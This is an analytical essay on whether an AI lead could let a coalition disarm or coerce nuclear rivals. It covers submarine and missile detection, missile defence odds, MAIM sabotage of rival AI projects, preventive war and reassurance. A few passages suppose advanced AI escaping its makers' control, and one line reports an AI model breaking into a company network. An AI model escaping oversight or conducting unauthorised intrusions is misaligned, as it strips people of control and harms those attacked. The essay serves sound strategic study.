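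AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sonar recordings, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects large constellations of satellites to search for submarines with radar and pulses of light. Radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions. Light can reveal a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow submarines continuously.

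Specialists in submarine warfare are more doubtful. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the proposed technologies and found that only AI processing of sonar recordings could improve detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the same sensors can protect them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, in places such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where they can lay mines and send ships and aircraft after intruders. The most dangerous intruders are American attack submarines, which numbered 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

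The target can also jam the searchers' sensors or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. These tricks don't require AI as good as the coalition's.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could make submarines vulnerable again for a time. But he says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose its largest cities.

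Stefanick's forecast of 20 years of safety assumes that science advances at roughly its usual speed. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. At that speed, 20 years of progress could take two. The attacker would still have to manufacture the sensors, place them in hostile waters and test them at sea, which AI might not speed up nearly as much. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has a sound way to project how much AI will accelerate science.

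AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China displays its launchers at parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train a model on. But the attacker has to hit the truck before it drives far away. Suppose the truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover that circle. After half an hour, the attacker would need more than 100. The truck has to stay on usable ground, which reduces these numbers, but doubling its speed would roughly quadruple them.

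*Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, presents a simulation of radar satellites searching for such trucks. Tracking them took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and the target could defeat the system with cheap countermeasures. Lalwani mentions countermeasures such as nets over roads and decoy trucks. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li is less sure that China's DF-31 missiles would survive, because the American arsenal is so large, but he doubts that radar could follow them continuously.

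FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. Finding 80 per cent of the trucks instead of 40 is a large improvement, even if complete success remains out of reach. But AI can also design better decoys. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception more than detection, making it what Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* calls a "fog of war machine".

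### Stopping the order to launch

An attacker might prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an enemy track the mobile command posts or damage the satellites, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible method and the hardest to assess.

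GPT-6.2 Astra's successful break-ins were into a company network that nobody was guarding. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world, with several backups that use different software and frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside undetected for a long time. A target that found the intruder might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack could give the rest of a first strike more time. Pimpale also thinks outright hacking of the warning systems is unlikely, although AI might find ways to confuse or delay them.

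Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and even killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

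Other states could copy these arrangements fairly cheaply. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that a government afraid of assassination by drones might let more people order a launch. It might also build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps sending a code to stop it. Both would make accidental nuclear war more likely. A coalition could therefore improve its chance of disabling China's command network and still end up in more danger because of how China responded.

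### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound. In that time the defender has to detect it, predict its path and hit it, while the missile may be releasing decoys that look like warheads. AI could help tell the decoys from the warheads, but it would need good data on the decoys, and the state that owns the missiles can hide the decoys' real behaviour during tests or alter it.

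The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for this purpose. They are meant to stop missiles from states such as North Korea, not Russia's and China's advanced ones, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55 per cent, which means they would stop about 24 of 600 warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites an American Physical Society study that concluded the system was unlikely to be reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest small attacks.

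Golden Dome, the missile shield that the Trump administration is developing, would add interceptors in orbit. The United States considered a similar scheme, Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s and early 1990s. Launches are much cheaper now, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) notes that Starlink already has more than 10,000 satellites. But Albon's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports that launches are not the main expense. A shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Winter-Levy. The physicists Lamb and Grego reject the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026).

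Golden Dome's aims are also narrower than a coalition would need. It is meant to defend against rogue attacks and attempts to kill the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Pimpale thinks the United States might need around 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands on the ground to stop the missiles that survived a first strike on a major power. The number in space is so high because the interceptors would keep circling the Earth, and most would be too far away when the missiles took off.

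A state facing such a shield could build more missiles, launch them all at once, or deliver a bomb another way. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles. A government might also smuggle a small nuclear device into the attacker's country before a war began.

### Could AI make the hardware cheap enough?

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would overcome all these obstacles. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagined sensors finding the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into enemy territory to sabotage nuclear forces. He also thought robot factories might make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

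He didn't calculate what any of this would require. Goldstein and Salib reply that nuclear weapons may be hard for AI to disable because they are fairly primitive and not connected to a network. They think the most common mistake in debates about AI is underrating it, and the second most common is assuming it can do anything.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, bases his argument on less exotic technology. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by doing engineers' and administrators' work. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites, drones and interceptors in numbers that are too expensive today. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would make leaders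 more willing to consider one.

Pimpale's main argument compares the price of defence with the price of attack. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. Pimpale supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which reverses the advantage. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The defender would still lose the contest if it needed two interceptors for each missile or had to shoot at cheap decoys.

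Even the tenfold reduction is a lot to expect from automating desk work. At the two rocket companies Pimpale looked at, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would still have to be paid, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, everything else would also have to become three to five times cheaper.

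Pimpale thinks this is possible, since many components are expensive mainly because so few are made. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers the cost of design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. He may be right about such components, but fuel, metal and factory work will not become cheap in the same way unless robots improve too.

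Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. China's best public models are about three to seven months behind America's, and Pimpale estimates the American lead at seven months. He thinks a leader would need two to five years to build its new forces once it had a sufficient lead in AI. Unless the gap widened, China would have AI as good as the leader's original system long before the leader had finished, and could use it to design cheaper missiles and decoys. Pimpale thinks the gap might widen once governments treated AI research as a military secret and researchers could no longer carry ideas from one company to another.

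Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the result depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than the target can adapt. They concede that a very fast takeoff, with AI going from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. But they expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt whatever the AI invents. They also expect nuclear states to protect their arsenals before almost anything else. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading and enlarging their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

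### Surprise or coercion?

Pimpale considers a disarming strike easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons and have only a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles from an attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the attacked country's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

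To coerce its rival, a coalition has to make a demand before it attacks. The demand would give the rival a strong reason to move its missile trucks out of their bases and its submarines out to sea, and the attack would then no longer be feasible.

It could instead build up its forces openly until the rival saw that resistance was hopeless. Pimpale thinks the rival might then give in without a fight. He accepts that an open buildup would also give the rival time to prepare countermeasures, but he expects the side with better AI to keep overcoming them.

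China might not notice some American advances, such as AI that was much better at finding its missile launchers in satellite images the United States already had. Such an advantage would be useful for a surprise attack, but the United States could not use it to frighten China into closing a data centre without revealing it. China could then start moving its launchers differently.

### When 97 per cent is not enough

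Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's arsenal by recent outside estimates. A first strike destroys 97 per cent of them, leaving 18, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of those. On average, 1.8 warheads reach their targets.

Each of the original 600 has a 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 chance of getting through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none does is

(1 − 0.003)<sup>600</sup> ≈ 0.16

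or about one in six. For a 99 per cent chance that none got through, the defences would have to stop about 99.94 per cent of the survivors. And if the rival doubled its arsenal while the attacker's success rates stayed the same, the one-in-six chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

A leader would not know these success rates in advance, because the armed forces can test an interceptor against a practice missile but cannot rehearse an attack on every Chinese submarine, launcher and silo at once. If the strike actually destroyed 94 per cent of the warheads and the defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, about seven warheads would get through. The chance that none would get through would be less than one in a thousand.

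The outcomes would not be independent either. Suppose the defences stop every warhead nine times in ten, but one time in ten a new kind of decoy defeats them completely. They still stop 90 per cent of warheads on average. The chance that none arrives rises to about 90 per cent, but there is now a one-in-ten chance that all 18 do.

One mistake could also ruin several parts of the plan at once. If the rival learned of the attack early, it could launch many of its missiles before the strike landed, and these might overwhelm the interceptors. Suppose the chance of this is 10 per cent, and that half the warheads would then escape the strike and half of those would get past the defences. If the rival did learn early, 150 warheads would arrive, which raises the average across all cases from 1.8 to about 17.

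Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike has any value. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. Its supporters also think a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit its own losses.

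A coalition convinced that a rival's AI might kill everyone could accept more damage than most governments would. But its leaders would have to weigh nuclear retaliation, whose effects they understand fairly well, against a danger from AI that they might still doubt. Pimpale mentions a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, the United States might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States didn't try, just as it had not attacked the Soviet Union when it alone had atomic bombs.

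### Would a narrower demand work?

Nuclear weapons don't protect a country against every kind of pressure. Goldstein and Salib observe that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to risk nuclear war over Ukraine was not believable. They think a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory, but might have to accept defeats elsewhere.

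Some states have attacked nuclear powers directly. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* cites Iran's missile and drone attacks on Israel and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A coalition might likewise sabotage or bomb one Chinese data centre without first disarming China, and China might choose not to respond with nuclear weapons. But Iran's attacks did not make Israel give up anything it considered vital. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, at best.

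Whether China agreed to a demand would depend on how much it thought it would lose by agreeing. Suppose it counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and thinks refusing carries a 5 per cent risk of one. Refusing then has an expected loss of 5. If it counts letting inspectors into its largest data centres as a loss of only 1, it should agree. But if it had to abandon advanced AI while the coalition kept its own, it might expect to end up at the coalition's mercy and put the loss at 50. It should then refuse unless the risk of war was above 50 per cent. The coalition would run the same risk of war, so it would need to care about the demand at least as much as China did.

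A demand about AI could easily become one of these larger demands. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would eventually want to enter military sites, perhaps including some connected with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake in the race to AGI. A Chinese official who believed the same about China's survival would see even a modest restriction as a step towards defeat.

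The ability to carry out a disarming strike could make this worse. China would have no assurance that the coalition would stop at data centres once China could no longer retaliate, so it might fight hardest over the first demand, while its weapons still worked. A coalition that left China's deterrent alone could more credibly promise to demand nothing else. China would also lose less by agreeing if the coalition accepted the same inspections and limits on its own AI, but the coalition would then give up part of the lead it had meant to rely on.

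## What would rivals do before the lead became decisive?

A state that expects a rival to dominate it later has a reason to fight while it still can. The rising state may sincerely promise to leave the other alone, and both may prefer that to war, but nothing would stop the rising state from breaking its promise once power had shifted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose the United States and China value everything in dispute between them at 100, and each now holds 50. A war today would be an even contest in which each side lost 10 to the damage, so China could expect to end up with 40. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it, China would keep only 5. China would therefore do better to fight now if it put the chance of being dominated above about 22 per cent, and to wait if it put the chance lower. If China would lose 45 to the damage,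 as it might in a nuclear war, it would never gain by starting one. Much therefore depends on whether China can find a less damaging way to stop the American project.

Rivals could launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that opponent is imminent. In a chapter on such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power stations or researchers. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a false belief that it is about to become decisive could be enough to start a war.

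China might still prefer to avoid violence. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans get there first, steal the results and put them to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

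James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI, as do Winter-Levy and Lalwani. He concludes that governments have less reason to take extreme measures for fear that a rival will get advanced AI first. If Chinese leaders agreed with him, they would be less likely to attack. But a lead too weak to frighten them could not force them to close China's data centres either.

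### Why a race for dominance may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions behind racing, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make the race a bad idea, because China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. It would have to attack before the project succeeded, since it could not resist a decisive advantage afterwards.

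They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. China might not have realised what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult for a project of that size. Or China might think its chance of winning was high enough that it preferred to keep racing. This third situation requires a close race, with no spare months for safety work. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted would leave time for that work, but China would then know that it was losing.

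Better security can make an attack more likely, because it could stop China from stealing American models, which is China's most peaceful way to shrink the lead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security would probably mean putting the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

A leader that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be a threat to its makers, and racing leaves them less time to make it safe.

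This argument doesn't work against people who expect a lead in AI to bring only modest advantages, but those people have little reason to think a small coalition could police the world. A coalition could aim for a lead large enough to restrain weaker states but too small to threaten China's survival, though China would have to believe that the lead would stay that small.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by racing only if the other races, and should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

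The result depends on how much winning is worth. If racing alone were worth 9, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they think even the winner would probably face war, an AI it couldn't control, or the loss of its own democracy.

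### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but think it can help keep the peace. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect other states to disable such a project before it finished. If every government knew this, none would gain much by trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

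They set out an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage the training so that the finished AI performed badly, and then use cyberattacks that the victim would notice. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres or their power stations, which they think are probably unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI.

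They doubt that anyone could protect a large project from all this. Data centres above ground currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and its owner would struggle to add more chips later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

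The threats alone might not keep the peace, so the authors propose several precautions:

- Governments should tell one another what would provoke each step, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war.
- They should build large data centres far from cities.
- They should stop chip smuggling, because a reckless group with many chips might ignore the threats.
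- They should allow inspections, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone when deciding whether to attack.
- They should agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues want this standoff to delay superintelligence and give governments a reason to accept verification. They don't expect it to last for decades.

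Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the great powers would detect, deter and disable one another's forbidden projects. A small coalition that tried to keep the most advanced AI for itself would be among the first targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on the grounds that China would be likely to act against the project rather than wait for the winner's terms.

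### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises MAIM as the argument that great powers will fear for their survival and will therefore forcibly stop their rivals. Great powers could have that fear without responding to it with force.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of attack would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, and thinks intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. He worries most that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia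 and might start a war by mistake.

Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman had raised another problem in 2025. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. A government that values success at $10 trillion should go ahead with a $200 billion project even if it expects rivals to wreck the project 97 times out of 100. Sabotage might still stop the project, but the threat of it would not have deterred the government.

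Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even without MAIM, and that MAIM would give those states milder steps to take first and a way to explain what they object to.

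They also think the threats are useful against a government determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres, other states would learn more about its intentions. Unlike nuclear retaliation, MAIM does not depend on identifying who carried out an attack. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who was responsible.

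Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at AI research that runs entirely without humans. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that most projections suggest it would take months to years, and add that even a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

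The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger, since governments could decide to sabotage an AI project without having read about MAIM. It is weaker on red lines. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest that automation is spreading task by task, so an outside government may find it very hard to tell when a company's research has gone from mostly to fully automated. An earlier red line would leave more time to respond, but it would also cover much of what the leading companies already do.

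### The leader is a target too

China could use all of these methods against the coalition. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax and that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

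China would also have the easier task. It would only have to delay the coalition by the length of the coalition's lead to catch up, while the coalition would have to hold back every dangerous project for years. If the true gap is about three months, as public models suggest, one successful operation that delayed the American companies by that long would close it. Such an operation would be more rewarding if the coalition took over the leading companies and put their work in a few secure sites.

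If the United States and China each delayed the other by a year, the American lead over China would stay the same, but everyone else would catch up by a year. A long exchange of sabotage could therefore produce a third serious contender.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used game theory to model this rivalry for RAND. In the simplest version, the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage even though they would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating.

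Philip Root then added "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition made the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate, since they can punish cheating later. The outlook improved only when Root included dangers that build up for both countries as AI advances, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These dangers could make it worthwhile to cooperate on keeping AI from spreading.

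Root reaches a different result from Katzke and Futerman mainly because they assume different payoffs from winning. Sabotage and racing look attractive to a government that thinks it can win safely, but if it thinks the winner will probably suffer too, restraint can be the best choice for both governments. Neither model can show which belief is correct, and the two governments may disagree.

### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

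Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever path AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The United States would make its AI industry better able to withstand attack, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If China could not stop American AI by attacking it, it would have less reason to try. The United States would also have less to fear from coming second if it could cope with Chinese weapons as they appeared.

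Mazarr wants similar protection, and he wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must act or be conquered. He reports that neither government seems to expect such a moment now. But if progress were sudden, a strategy designed for gradual change might give both governments too little time.

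Protecting a target is expensive, and its owner pays for most of the protection in advance. Mueller points out that a defence that leaves some weak points may be worth little, because the attacker can aim for them. A high chance of failure also deters attackers only if they lose something by trying. A state that can launch a hundred cheap cyberattacks may not mind if 99 of them fail.

Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable to attack. It is as much a problem for a small coalition, because China could copy the measures that protect American data centres and use them to protect its own. War would then be less likely, but the coalition would also be less able to disable a forbidden Chinese project by force. The coalition would do best if only its own projects were protected, and China has strong reason to prevent that.

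### Can the leader promise not to dominate?

Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could reassure its rivals while staying ahead. Under their strategy of "restraint," the United States would show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if it gained the power to do so.

The promise doesn't have to be fully believed. In the example where China should attack once the chance of being dominated exceeds about 22 per cent, China might see a 50 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If China is also certain that the United States would use that advantage, it should attack. If assurances persuade China that the chance of use is only 40 per cent, the chance of being dominated falls to 20 per cent, and China does slightly better by waiting. A rival that expects to catch up eventually may also need reassurance for only a few years.

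Many ordinary ways of showing good faith work badly here. A government can sometimes show it is serious by spending money it can't recover, but an aggressive government would spend the money too, because it has even more to gain if nobody attacks it before it becomes dominant. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but a country that no longer needs the others may not care about its reputation. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once domination becomes possible.

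Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would constrain the US government. Congress could take more control over decisions to use force, including covert action. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how their models behave. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. A dominant United States might seize the chips back, but it would have to do so while also attacking the rival.

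Another speculative idea is the "active shield", a weapon with built-in limits that let it fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the limits or fool the weapon, and that such weapons made up a large enough share of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most drastic of these measures today.

The strongest guarantees would also make policing harder. A weapon that can only respond to an attack cannot destroy a data centre whose owner has attacked nobody. An AI that reliably respected other countries' sovereignty might refuse to break into their networks. The coalition could write an exception for forbidden AI projects, but China would then have to trust the coalition not to stretch the exception.

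### Pressing for terms that suit both sides

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Eric Drexler suggests that when distrust, habit or ignorance keeps a rival from seeing its own interest, a state should press it into an arrangement that leaves both safer. Most coercion instead tries to make the other side give something up.

In Drexler's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 95 if both seek security through defence. If one side achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try for domination, each risks losing 100 for a chance at gaining 100. A side certain of winning would gain only 5 more by dominating than by cooperating, and a side that saw more than a 2.5 per cent chance of losing should prefer to cooperate. He keeps the winner's extra gain small because he expects advanced AI to create enough wealth for everyone, though he admits this may undervalue the pleasure of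 crushing an adversary.

The arrangement would require huge numbers of weapons, made with AI's help, that can defend a country but not threaten another, and ways to verify what each side had built. Drexler thinks governments rule this out because they assume it is technically impossible. The side that understood the possibility first would publish the evidence and warn its rival that continuing the arms race could destroy them both. He prefers warnings to threats because the danger exists whether or not anyone is willing to carry out a punishment.

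Drexler's terms give the rival more than Aschenbrenner's offer, in which the leader gets clearly ahead and then promises not to interfere. Under Drexler's terms, China could defend itself even if the leader broke that promise. But the plan depends on defences that do not exist yet, and the AI needed to design them might arrive only after the dangerous period had begun. The leader would also have to help make its rival secure, and could then no longer force that rival to shut down a project. The two would therefore have to agree on limits for AI as part of the same bargain.

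### Bringing the strongest rival inside

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues centres on such a bargain. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and they could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. Both would accept the limits on training, chips and research. Each would keep its own means of checking the other, because Scher and colleagues assume that neither would trust the other's word.

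The two countries would then try to get every other country to join. Members could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If one of them still worked towards superintelligence, the members could use stronger means to disrupt the project. The authors expect that a coalition led by these two countries, if worried enough, could bring in or suppress every other potential developer.

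This removes much of the reason for a preventive attack. China would not have to fear what the United States might do with a growing lead, because the United States would stop extending it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. Outsiders would also find it harder to play the two powers against each other. A country that was refused American chips could not turn to Huawei, and China would have no reason to withhold rare earths from governments that enforced the rules.

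The commitment problem would be smaller but would remain. Each country would worry that the other was running a secret project on some of the chips that the draft leaves in place. Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets. The authors accept that leaders may one day have to either trust that no hidden project is about to succeed or leave the agreement and try to build superintelligence themselves.

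The two governments are also not ready to sign. Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency. There is some encouragement from Rendall and colleagues, who wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Amodei doubts that China would join even a pause.

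Russia would remain a nuclear-armed outsider if it refused to join. Its AI industry is weak, and the United States and China could deny it chips, but they would be no better able to destroy its nuclear forces than before. They would also have agreed to stop training more powerful models, so their lead over outsiders would shrink whenever an outsider made progress. To enforce the rules, they would have to rely increasingly on the trade, intelligence services and armed forces they already had.

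## What happened when one state held a commanding lead before?

Two countries have had something like the lead that a small coalition would want. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Britain had by far the world's strongest navy when it banned its own slave trade in 1807, and it spent the next 60 years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. The American monopoly did not prevent a Soviet bomb. Britain helped end the Atlantic slave trade, but most slave ships got past its navy while the trade lasted.

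### Cornering the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. They wanted to keep the ore from the Soviet Union and other countries, much as Washington now tries to keep advanced chips from China. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ran the trust. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project paid tens of millions of dollars into his personal bank account to keep the money secret and avoid oversight by Congress. Most of the trust's uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and in 1945 Belgium agreed to give the trust exclusive rights there.

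Groves (1945) estimated in a secret December letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, that the trust's group of nations controlled 97 per cent of current uranium output. The group had only 35 per cent of the large deposits of poor ore that a country might develop if it ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves concluded that complete control was impossible.

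The Soviet Union built its bomb regardless of cost. The best ore in American hands was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the trust significantly hampered the Soviet project. But Stalin could make the whole economy serve the project while an impoverished population went without, so a shortage that might have persuaded most governments to wait only slowed his.

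### An arsenal too small to police with

The United States had very few bombs for most of its monopoly. These are the official totals from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

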